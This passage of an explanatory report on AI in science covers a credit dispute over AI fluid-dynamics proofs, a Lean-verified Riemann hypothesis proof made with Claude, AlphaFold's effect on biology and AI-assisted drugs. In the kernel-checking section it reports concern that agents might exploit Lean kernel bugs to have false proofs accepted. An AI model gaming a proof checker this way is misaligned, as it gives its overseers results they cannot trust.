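Both sides agree that OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that turned out to be about Alpöge and Buckmaster, and that the pair were the first to prove the forced Euler result. They dispute whether OpenAI knew more than the rumours and whether the pair's unpublished work helped its model.

Buckmaster says that he and Alpöge put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. On 6 September, people at OpenAI told him that a model had proved a blow-up for Navier–Stokes with a smooth force. The word "forced" alarmed him, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route and doubted that a model would find it within days from the problem statement alone. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI first described the work as needing very little human input, and he learned only during the conversation that a whole team had been involved. He asked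 whether the model had trained on his Codex sessions and says he got no answer. He also says that when he threatened to go public, the reply was "Why would you ruin your career?" He does not accuse anyone of taking the work and says he does not know whether OpenAI used his data.

OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before it became public. It says it gave all four versions of the problem to different groups of agents, which would explain why some of them considered an outside force. It also says that it offered the pair a joint announcement and access to its prompts, and that its proofs differ significantly from theirs. The company wrote in its announcement that it could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

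Comparing the proofs is unlikely to show whether there was a leak. Both groups built on the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so the proofs could use similar methods without any leak. Different proofs would not rule out a leak, because just knowing that the forced route worked would have been a valuable hint.

OpenAI's internal records would be much better evidence. Dated prompts and the messages that passed on the rumour would show whether staff favoured the forced versions from the start, and whether anyone had told them about the method. Training records would show whether the model learned from the Codex sessions. The dates do not rule this out, since OpenAI began training the model on 28 August, 13 days after the pair's breakthrough, and continued during the effort. The type of account also matters. *OpenAI says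 AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that OpenAI may train on content from personal accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business accounts by default. Since OpenAI holds most of these records, an independent auditor would need its cooperation.

### Missing credit in the Yang–Mills proof

An AI can also fail to credit work that anyone can read. In late October, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions (three of space and one of time). The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and physicists had used it for decades without such a proof. The proof solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half is to prove that the theory has a "mass gap", meaning its lightest particle has a mass greater than zero.

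OpenAI took its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five experts chaired by the physicist David Gross. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee reports that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was really Yang–Mills theory, a mismatch that Lean could not have caught. The proof passed the stronger tests that the committee then devised, but the committee also found that the earlier work behind the construction "is not properly credited".

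This can happen without anyone hiding anything, because a model learns from a vast number of papers and may reuse an idea without identifying its source. First Proof, the test that uses mathematicians' unpublished problems, now measures how well models cite their sources. First Proof (2026) reports that in the third round, in October, expert reviewers found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. The figure was seven for ProofCouncil, a system that uses the same model but much more computing. The gap suggests that developers can reduce the problem by paying for more computing.

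### Why credit affects the pace of research

Being first helps mathematicians win jobs, grants and prizes. Sharing an unfinished idea can bring corrections and new collaborators, but it also gives rivals a chance to finish first. That risk used to be limited, because a rival who heard about a promising approach might need months or years to make it work. OpenAI's agents needed 88 hours. A rumour that Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a prize problem prompted the effort, but they had not solved one at that point.

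Researchers who expect to lose ideas this way have reason to keep them secret for longer. Several groups may then repeat the same work, and mistakes may go unnoticed. Axios also asks whether scientists can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. Those who decide they cannot would give up whatever speed the tools offer. These effects follow from researchers' incentives, but their size is unknown.

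Fear of losing credit can also make people publish too soon. Tao writes that outside events forced Alpöge and Buckmaster to release their September papers far earlier than planned. Buckmaster apologised for the Euler paper, which he said "can only be described as AI slop". The theorem became public sooner, but other mathematicians had to work harder to learn anything from it.

Research can lose contributions like Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's if people stop sharing their work. The two published their method while it still fell short of solving the prize problem, and others used it to go further within a few years. They have received generous credit so far. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, calls them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that he was very happy for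 Buckmaster, though "it would have been nice to do this ourselves".

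## The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge posted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. He and Tristan Buckmaster released their unforced fluid proofs the same day. The Riemann proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code, which Alpöge published with a four-page note but no paper. Within two days, volunteers had run enough checks to be confident that the proof is correct. Nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the whole argument.

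### What the hypothesis means for prime numbers

The hypothesis concerns the zeta function. To calculate it for a number *s*, raise every whole number to the power *s* and add up the reciprocals:

ζ(*s*) = 1/1ˢ + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At *s* = 2, for example, the total is about 1.645. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler found that the same function is also a product with one factor for each prime number:

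ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 7⁻ˢ) × …

The two formulas agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, as Dunn (2026) explains in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*. Facts about the zeta function are therefore also facts about the primes.

The sum has a finite total only when *s* is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way of extending the function to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also equals zero at infinitely many points whose real parts lie between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that these points all have a real part of ½.

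The position of the zeros matters because each one adds a ripple to the count of primes. A zero with real part β can shift the count of primes up to *x* by roughly *x*ᵝ. Every zero with real part below ½ is paired with one above ½, so the ripples are smallest if every zero has real part ½.

Near a large number *t*, about one whole number in ln *t* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these odds from 2 to *x* gives a well-known estimate of how many primes there are up to *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate is always less than √*x* × ln *x* / (8π) once *x* reaches 2,657. For *x* = 10²⁰, the square root is 10¹⁰, ln *x* is about 46 and 8π is about 25, so the error is at most about 1.8 × 10¹⁰. There are about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ primes up to 10²⁰, so the estimate is accurate to within one part in 100 million. Mathematicians have counted these primes and know that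 the real error is much smaller, but the hypothesis guarantees the limit for every larger *x* too, including numbers too large to count up to.

OpenAI's October release included a weaker result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which rules out zeros with a real part above 7/8, according to 新智元's *数学大爆炸！OpenAI 一夜攻克722个数学难题，准黎曼猜想已被证明* (2026). Ignoring some smaller factors, this limits the error to about *x* to the power 7/8. At *x* = 10²⁰ that is about 3 × 10¹⁷, or 14% of the count, so the result is little help at that size. It was still a breakthrough, because nobody had been able to rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The best recent progress by people was more modest. In 2024 James Maynard and Larry Guth tightened the limit on how many exceptions of a particular type there could be, beating a record more than 80 years old, according to Quanta Magazine.

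Alpöge's October proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, the claim that the zeros of Dirichlet L-functions also have real part ½. These functions are relatives of the zeta function that describe how primes are shared out among different groups. For instance, every prime above 5 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, and the functions show how evenly the primes split among these four endings.

### Claude's attempt in August

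Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, tried Claude on the problem before Alpöge did. In the summer he asked an unreleased version of the model to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Anthropic reports that the model tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again. This time it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (agents that each take on part of a larger task), while Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going".

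Claude raised the share of the zeros that mathematicians know to have real part ½ from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%, but it did not prove the hypothesis. It did this by combining a recent series of papers about the zeros with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000. It had subagents download 54 papers to check that nobody had already found the result. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then validated the proof, and Claude worked with another employee to write a version in Lean.

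Even a share of 100% would not prove the hypothesis, so 67.2% is not two-thirds of a proof. A share of an infinite collection is a limit, which leaves room for exceptions. In that sense, 100% of whole numbers are non-squares, although there are infinitely many perfect squares. Anthropic did not expect the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* judged the problem "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Sumner's experiment does show that someone with no mathematical training could get a new theorem from a strong model, though not the theorem Sumner had asked for.

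### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

Sumner had left the mathematical choices to Claude, and most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge worked with Claude for months and steered it repeatedly, according to a Quanta report summarised in Torres (2026), *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The successful argument took about six weeks of that time. Mowshowitz (2026), *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the timeline in Alpöge's note, which begins on 6 October and reaches the generalised hypothesis on 16 November.

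The starting point was a simpler setting, equations in finite number systems, where mathematicians proved a version of the hypothesis long ago. One such system is the remainders left after dividing by a prime. In this version, the number of solutions to an equation stays close to its expected value. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to bound that number.

Stepanov's method is to build a polynomial that has a zero of high multiplicity at every solution. The polynomial (*x* − 3)², for example, has a zero of multiplicity two at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting each one as many times as its multiplicity. So if every solution is a zero of multiplicity 10, there can be at most 10 solutions, and a higher multiplicity would reduce that maximum.

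The difficulty is that multiplicity has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Mathematicians can find the multiplicity of a polynomial's zero by differentiating the polynomial, but they have no ordinary way to differentiate a whole number.

Alpöge found a way into the problem in one of the less prominent arguments of OpenAI's October release, which he recognised as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. He already had two different ideas that worked together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude towards a situation in the original problem where they might also apply.

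Claude then suggested a substitute for multiplicity, which Maier (2026) describes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* as a chain of theta lifts. These operations turn one highly symmetric function into another, and each serves part of the purpose that multiplicity serves in Stepanov's argument. Claude proposed that for a sum over primes up to *X*, the chain should have about √*X* lifts, or roughly 1,000 for primes up to one million. Alpöge expected this detail to astonish other mathematicians.

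He also wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He said he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the later steps, and for those parts he loosely paraphrased an AI-written summary that he warned might make no sense. His note is therefore good evidence of his own contribution, but much weaker evidence of how the rest of the proof works. It also can't show why he succeeded where others had not. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) asks in *Initial Thoughts on RH* how much of this success came from skill in directing AI and how much from access to better models and more computing power, and guesses that both contributed.

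Hardly anyone expected a proof so soon. In October Terence Tao said on a podcast that AI still couldn't make headway on the problem, and predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050, as Zador recounts in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. In March he had thought such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. As far as mathematicians can tell, the proof contains no new type of mathematics, but its use of theta lifts in place of multiplicity does look like a new connection. Forecasters on the website Metaculus still expected a proof around 2035, although Mowshowitz points out that many of them don't update their forecasts often.

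### Checking 17 million lines

Yates notes that checking a proof of this importance usually takes months. This time volunteers did most of the checking in two days. They had a list of what to check because on 12 November Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who works on writing mathematics in Lean, had published four questions to ask about any AI-written Lean proof.

Buzzard first asks whether the formal statement matches the question people meant to ask. Alpöge used an existing definition of the hypothesis from Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Specialists had vetted that definition long before. After the announcement, volunteers reread the definitions and confirmed that they state the classical hypothesis, excluding the zeros at −2, −4 and so on.

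The code compiles if a computer can process every file without errors. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled it, followed by Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon University and then dozens of other people. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo compiled all 175,187 files on the university's servers and published the scripts so that anyone can repeat the test. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) gives the results.

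Buzzard then asks whether the code proves the stated theorem, since it might contain an altered definition or an unproved assumption. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the communities that maintain Lean and its library, Mathlib, reports that volunteers tried to rule this out by writing a separate file containing only Mathlib's version of the hypothesis. It also reports that two independent programs compared this version with Alpöge's theorem and found that they were the same. Rubinstein also found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

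Buzzard's last question is whether the proof exploits a bug in Lean itself. A small program called the kernel checks every Lean proof, and a faulty kernel could accept a false one. This worry had become more serious in 2026. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that AI models had become very good at finding such bugs, and that some people wondered whether an agent might use one instead of finding a valid proof. Breitner has not seen an agent do this without being asked to.

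The remedy is to run several kernels written by different people, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Rubinstein used Lean's own kernel and another called nanoda, which checked nearly 1.5 million definitions and theorems. Others ran con-leche, which Breitner had just finished, and a similar checker called con-ron. Both come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound.

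On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof. Maier reports that a few slow checks were still running the next morning, including the one Buzzard was waiting for. A shorter version of the proof, released four days after the joint statement, allowed the strictest test to run in full. The test took five hours and compared the theorems with their intended statements, and the proof passed all six kernels. Together these checks leave no reasonable doubt that the Riemann hypothesis is true and that this code proves it.

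The evidence for the generalised hypothesis is almost as strong. The joint statement certifies only the original hypothesis, but the code contains four more theorems, about Dirichlet L-functions, that passed the same machine checks. Rubinstein explains why their wording captures the generalised hypothesis for those functions. Some mathematicians use the same name for a claim about much broader families of functions, which the proof doesn't cover. Cook (2026), in *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis*, describes a sequence of conjectures in which the first two were proved together and the third, the extended hypothesis, was still open on 1 December. Alpöge expects his method to prove it too, given more time.

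Many recent AI proofs have not passed these tests. According to Torres, when Buzzard published the four questions, nobody had yet run the last two tests on many of OpenAI's October results. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written one. In such a case, the Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the written argument could contain mistakes. Alpöge's proof avoided this problem because it had no written version. Anyone who writes one will have to show that it is correct, because the existing Lean code will not automatically do so.

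### Certain but not understood

Alpöge's note put the written version at more than 250,000 pages, and he thought it too unreadable to publish. Three days later he called that figure a "joke", and the true length is about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Even at that length, a mathematician who got through ten pages a day would need more than 16 years to finish it.

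Buzzard's summary, quoted by McBurnett, was "we don't even know why the theorem is true". A readable argument would show mathematicians which facts the theorem depends on, and therefore what else the same idea might prove. Alpöge, for example, could build on OpenAI's October argument only after recognising what it did. The proof of the 7/8 result was also readable enough for specialists to work through it by 19 October, within two weeks of its release, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports. It helped that the proof used techniques they knew, including some by Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech, according to Georgia Tech's *Dunn's Research Contributes to OpenAI's Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*. Anyone trying to prove the extended hypothesis with Alpöge's method has much less explanation to work from.

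Some critics go further and deny that the code is a proof. De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, and has to give them insight. This is partly a disagreement about what the word "proof" means. If we accept their definition, the hypothesis is now certain but unproved, which seems odd. But they have a point that mathematicians valued proofs for insight as well as certainty.

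Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that Alpöge did not fully understand. Persiflage disagrees in a post and asks whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. A reader of the post adds that nobody understands the full classification of finite simple groups either, and mathematicians accept it. The comparison is limited because people wrote the classification and understood the parts they wrote. Still, Persiflage seems right that withholding the code would have helped nobody, since other mathematicians can't start explaining a proof they have never seen.

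On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The draft appeared a year earlier than planned. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Persiflage warns that problems found by AI are often easy to fix, but had doubts about Masullo's claims for other reasons. For now, the draft is not a substitute for understanding Alpöge's proof.

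Mathematicians also gain a good deal from simply knowing that the hypothesis is true. According to Maier, thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis or one of its relatives. Those that need only the original hypothesis, or the generalised one for Dirichlet L-functions, became theorems without anyone having to understand the new proof. Results that assume the extended hypothesis remain conditional.

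Volunteers have already proved one consequence in Lean. Robin's inequality puts an upper limit of about 1.781 × *n* × ln ln *n* on the sum of the divisors of a whole number *n*. The divisors of 10,080, for example, add up to 39,312, just under the limit of about 39,900. The inequality holds for every *n* above 5,040 if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is true. The volunteers combined an existing formal proof of this equivalence with Alpöge's code to prove the inequality for all such *n*.

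The proof added less knowledge than the list of new theorems suggests, because most number theorists already believed the hypothesis and worked as if it were true. A counterexample to the hypothesis can no longer undermine those theorems.

### Making the proof shorter

Volunteers began trying to shrink the code almost immediately, but their first attempts failed. They found that the final argument makes up only 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools used in the argument, many of them established theories that nobody had yet written in Lean. Deleting everything the final theorem did not use would have saved only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled, as Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*.

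Rewriting the proof worked far better than deleting parts of it. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a new version in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud machine, but the new one compiles in an hour or two on an ordinary computer. The other edition is about four times as long as the compact one, at about 300,000 lines, and includes explanations and a guide for human readers.

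Jay estimates that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. But the estimate uses the ratio of the original code to its supposed 250,000 pages, a figure that came from Alpöge's joke. Nobody knows yet how long a good written proof would be.

Rubinstein has started on one for the zeta function, using Claude, Codex and Gemini. The draft grew from 164 pages on 21 November to 265 the next day. It shows how the hypothesis follows from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two better-understood estimates. The draft does not prove the main inequality, which is the source of most of the difficulty. It breaks the inequality down into thirteen claims in classical language but proves none of them outright. Readers can see the outline of the argument, but they still have to rely on the Lean code for the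 hardest part.

Specialists have also begun to explain the proof to one another. On 1 December, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about it, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

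## Protein structures and drug candidates

Checking an AI system's answer in biology usually means measuring a real protein, or giving a drug to patients and waiting, whereas volunteers could check the Riemann proof in two days. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, is the best case for studying how the need for such tests affects the pace of research. Biologists have had its predictions since 2021, long enough for economists to look for effects.

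### How AlphaFold predicts a shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard types. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does and which other molecules can attach to it. Researchers can cheaply read the order of the amino acids from an organism's DNA, but the shape is much harder to find. Hill and Stein (2026) write in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that finding one structure experimentally can take months to years and cost $100,000 or more. Experimenters have published about 130,000 different structures since the 1970s, while databases contain hundreds of millions of amino acid sequences.

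AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in late 2020, starts with a protein's sequence and searches for related proteins in other species. It lines these up and looks for positions that change together. Suppose position 20 usually has a positive charge and position 85 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, even though they are far apart along the chain.

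The model uses many such clues to estimate how each pair of amino acids is arranged, and repeatedly revises these estimates to make them consistent. It then places every amino acid in space and gives each part of the structure a confidence score. The scores tend to be low for proteins with few known relatives and for regions with no fixed shape.

AlphaFold is a transformer, the type of AI that also runs chatbots, but DeepMind trained it on proteins instead of text (Fortune, 2025). Its fast predictions depend on slow laboratory work, because the training data were structures that experimenters had deposited in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, over five decades.

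In July 2021, DeepMind and its partners put hundreds of thousands of protein structures predicted by AlphaFold online for free. The database later grew to more than 200 million. A biologist studying an obscure protein could now look up its probable shape in minutes, and many graduate programmes now teach students to use AlphaFold. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

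### What AlphaFold changed for biologists

The most detailed evaluation covers publications, patents, clinical trials and protein structures from 2018 to early 2025. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science*, compared scientists who built on AlphaFold 2 with other structural biologists who had similar publication histories, disciplines and locations. They used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in each group's output instead of levels. If AlphaFold users went from 10 structures a year to 16 and similar scientists went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect of AlphaFold would be five extra structures a year.

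AlphaFold users submitted 45–49% more experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank than the comparison group. Their other gains were much smaller. Individual researchers published 2.5% more papers, laboratories published 5.1% more, and laboratories that used AlphaFold in their methods published 11.5% more. Google DeepMind (2025) highlights the finding that papers linked to AlphaFold were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found no such link for researchers or laboratories as a whole.

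These results may overstate AlphaFold's effect. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that the scientists who adopted it could have been more innovative or better funded in ways that matching did not account for. The Innovation Growth Lab, which carried out the evaluation, received support from Google DeepMind for the work but describes its assessment as independent.

Hill and Stein found that the rate at which experimenters determine structures has hardly changed across the whole field since 2021. This is compatible with the 45% gain that the first study found among AlphaFold users. Those users may have submitted more structures while other scientists submitted fewer, or the most productive laboratories may have been the ones that took up AlphaFold.

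The total did not fall, which is also surprising because AlphaFold offers a cheap substitute for many of these experiments. One reason is that biologists use its predictions in their experiments. In X-ray crystallography, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and reconstruct the protein's structure from the resulting pattern, which is easier with a similar structure as a starting point. NBER's *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation*, a summary of the study, reports that among proteins with no similar experimental structure, the use of such starting points rose by 21 percentage points. By the end of the study, more than half of these structures relied on a starting point from AlphaFold. Another reason Hill and Stein suggest is that established scientists may prefer to continue the work they trained for.

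AlphaFold had a clearer effect on which proteins biologists study. Before AlphaFold, only 8% of the 570,000 proteins in a curated database had an experimental structure, so its predictions were new information for the other 92%. Basic research on those proteins rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known.

The 15–40% increase is in research on the new proteins relative to the known ones, not in biology's total output. If biologists wrote 100 papers on each group and then moved 10 from the known proteins to the new ones, research on the new proteins would rise by 22% relative to the known ones (110 papers against 90), with no increase in the total. A shift like this can still be valuable, because biologists had neglected many proteins only for lack of a structure.

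The early stages of drug development show no such shift so far. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether small molecules attach to a given protein. They found no increase in the three years after AlphaFold's release for proteins whose structures it had newly revealed. The data are noisy and leave out tests that companies keep private. Hill and Stein suggest that biologists first need to learn what these proteins do, so knowing a protein's structure removes only one of the bottlenecks.

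### Rentosertib, from target to trial

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein, called the target, and changing what it does. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, scar tissue builds up in the lungs, and half of untreated patients die within two to three years. The two established drugs, nintedanib and pirfenidone, slow the damage but do not reverse it.

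Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe the search in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. An AI platform called PandaOmics combined measurements of patients' tissue, maps of how proteins interact, and text from papers, trials and grant applications. The researchers limited it to certain signalling proteins and set it to favour new targets that a small molecule could reach. It ranked a protein called TNIK first. Scientists had already linked TNIK to several processes that drive scarring, but had not studied it as a target for this disease.

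A second platform, Chemistry42, then generated molecules to block TNIK. The researchers chose which pocket of the protein to target and which contacts the molecule should make, using experimental structures rather than AlphaFold predictions. They then made and tested the most promising compounds. The early ones bound strongly to TNIK but dissolved poorly, and liver preparations broke them down too fast. Further rounds of design solved these problems and produced rentosertib. "AI co-developed" seems the fairest label, since the AI supplied the target and candidate structures while people set the design constraints and did the testing.

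It took about 18 months to go from searching for a target to having a molecule ready for formal safety studies. Insilico Medicine (2026) says early discovery usually takes 2.5 to 4 years, which would mean a saving of 1 to 2.5 years. This is the company's own comparison, and nobody ran the same project without AI.

After safety tests in healthy people, Insilico gave the drug to patients in a small, early trial known as phase 2a. *AI Meets IPF*, a post by the company's researchers, reports that 71 patients at 22 sites in China received a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving what. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also looked for possible benefit by measuring forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath.

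The 18 patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 millilitres, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.9 to 185.9. The 17 on placebo lost 20.3 millilitres, with an interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. The difference is about 119 millilitres, with a range of about −10 to +250 by a rough calculation from the two intervals. The drug may well work, but the trial was too small to rule out that it has no effect on lung function.

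Side effects are another concern. Buntz (2025), in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*, notes that seven patients, four of whom were also taking nintedanib, stopped treatment because of liver injury or dysfunction. Only 67% of patients on the highest dose completed the course, compared with 88% on placebo.

Insilico Medicine decided to skip the usual larger phase 2 trial in China and go straight to phase 3, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*. The trial will compare rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. Its main measure is the yearly decline in lung capacity, Respiratory Therapy reports. Insilico announced on 9 September 2026 that the first patient had received a dose, so nobody will know for some time whether the drug works.

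### Zasocitinib is closer to approval

Zasocitinib, another drug often described as AI-designed, has gone further. It is a pill for the skin disease psoriasis and now belongs to the Japanese company Takeda. In one late-stage trial programme, more than half of patients had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, and about 30% had completely clear skin (AJMC, 2025). Zasocitinib also beat Sotyktu, an approved drug with the same target, in a direct comparison (Taylor, 2026, *Takeda's TYK2 inhibitor beats Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in phase 3 psoriasis showdown*).

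The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is reviewing Takeda's application, which is based on phase 3 data from nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). The agency is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Chemists at Nimbus Therapeutics designed it with software from the company Schrödinger. In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's Graham Heap calls this "AI assisted design". But Schrödinger's *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor* describes large-scale physics simulations that calculate how strongly a molecule should attach to its target. That target, the protein TYK2, was also already well known, and the team changed its approach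 after other scientists published promising data. Zasocitinib is therefore AI-assisted at most. It is good evidence that computers can help chemists design an effective drug, but weaker evidence that AI can propose new targets.

Nimbus and Schrödinger began working together in 2016, so the project will have taken about 11 years even if the FDA approves the drug in March 2027.

### Hypotheses tested in the laboratory

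General-purpose models can also suggest what to test. Google's AI co-scientist is a group of Gemini-based agents that read the literature, propose hypotheses and criticise one another's proposals. Gary Peltz of Stanford University asked it for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a buildup of scar tissue. It proposed three types of drugs that affect how cells switch genes on and off. Peltz picked two other targets himself from the literature.

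Peltz's laboratory tested all five ideas on tiny pieces of human liver tissue grown from stem cells, and published the results in 2025. Drugs for two of the AI's three suggestions reduced the scarring, while neither of Peltz's choices did. That is encouraging but could easily be luck. If two of the five ideas work, someone picking three at random has a 30% chance of including both.

The suggestions were also less original than they might seem. Steven O'Reilly of the biotechnology company Alcyomics told New Scientist that the drugs were already well known to act against fibrosis. A similar objection applies to the system's most famous result, about how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Within two days it proposed an explanation that José Penadés's team at Imperial College London had spent years establishing and had not yet published. However, the system had been given a 2023 paper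 by the same team that contained much of the answer. Penadés replied that the parts of the answer were all in print but nobody else had put them together.

Robin, a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, took on more of the process in 2025. It proposed that a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, should help cells at the back of the eye clear debris. People tested its suggested drugs on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed the next round. This led to ripasudil, an existing glaucoma drug, which made the cells clear more debris. Related drugs had already attracted interest for eye disease, so here too the AI's contribution was partly to find a promising use for a known drug.

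Finding overlooked connections is useful, as the forgotten solutions to Erdős problems showed. But a forgotten proof settles a mathematical question once it is found, while a drug that works on cells in a dish still has to go through trials, and most such drugs never become treatments.

### Why trials limit the gain

Suppose, using invented figures, that a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with five years for discovery and laboratory work and seven for trials and approval. If AI halves the time for discovery and laboratory work, the drug arrives after 9.5 years, about a fifth sooner.

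| Scenario | Discovery | Trials and approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 years | 7 years | 12 years |
| AI halves discovery | 2.5 years | 7 years | 9.5 years |
| Discovery is instant | 0 years | 7 years | 7 years |
| AI halves discovery, and trials and approval take two years less | 2.5 years | 5 years | 7.5 years |

Even if drug discovery were instant, the wait would still be seven years. Halving discovery time and cutting two years from trials and approval would save almost as much time as making discovery instant.

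Rentosertib shows why clinical trials are hard to shorten. Each patient in the phase 2a trial took the drug for only 12 weeks, but the trial ran from June 2023 to August 2024, largely because enrolment took nine months. At that pace, enrolling 320 patients for phase 3 would take more than three years. Adding hospitals could speed up enrolment, but the last patient will still need 52 weeks of treatment because the trial measures decline over a year. Some side effects also take months to appear.

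Many patients are needed because random differences between people can hide a drug's effect. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of patients. In phase 2a, the difference between the highest dose and placebo was uncertain by about 130 millilitres either way. With 160 patients in each group and similar variation between them, the uncertainty would fall to about 43 millilitres.

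A more effective drug would need a smaller trial. If its effect is twice as large, the trial needs a quarter as many patients. Amodei argues in *Machines of Loving Grace* that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, and that AI could speed them up by designing better ones. This is plausible, but researchers would still have to wait for slow diseases to progress and late side effects to appear.

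Trials could be shorter if an early sign reliably predicted the outcome. In the rentosertib trial, blood levels of a protein linked to scarring fell most in patients whose lungs improved. If larger trials confirm that this protein predicts lung function over the following years, later trials could measure it after a few weeks, but the trials needed to confirm this would be long. Skipping a phase, as Insilico did, also saves time, but more patients then take a drug whose benefits and risks are less certain.

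AI could also help by choosing drugs that fail less often. Raising the share of drugs that pass phase 2 from 40% to 60% would get 50% more drugs through the same number of trials, even if no trial got shorter. There is little sign yet that AI has raised the pass rate. Buntz reports that drugs originating with AI have passed phase 2 at roughly the usual rate of 40%, and that two early ones, from Exscientia and BenevolentAI, were high-profile failures. The rate for AI drugs is based on a small number of drugs, most of them designed with older systems, so drugs designed with newer systems may do better.

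## New materials for batteries, catalysts and carbon capture

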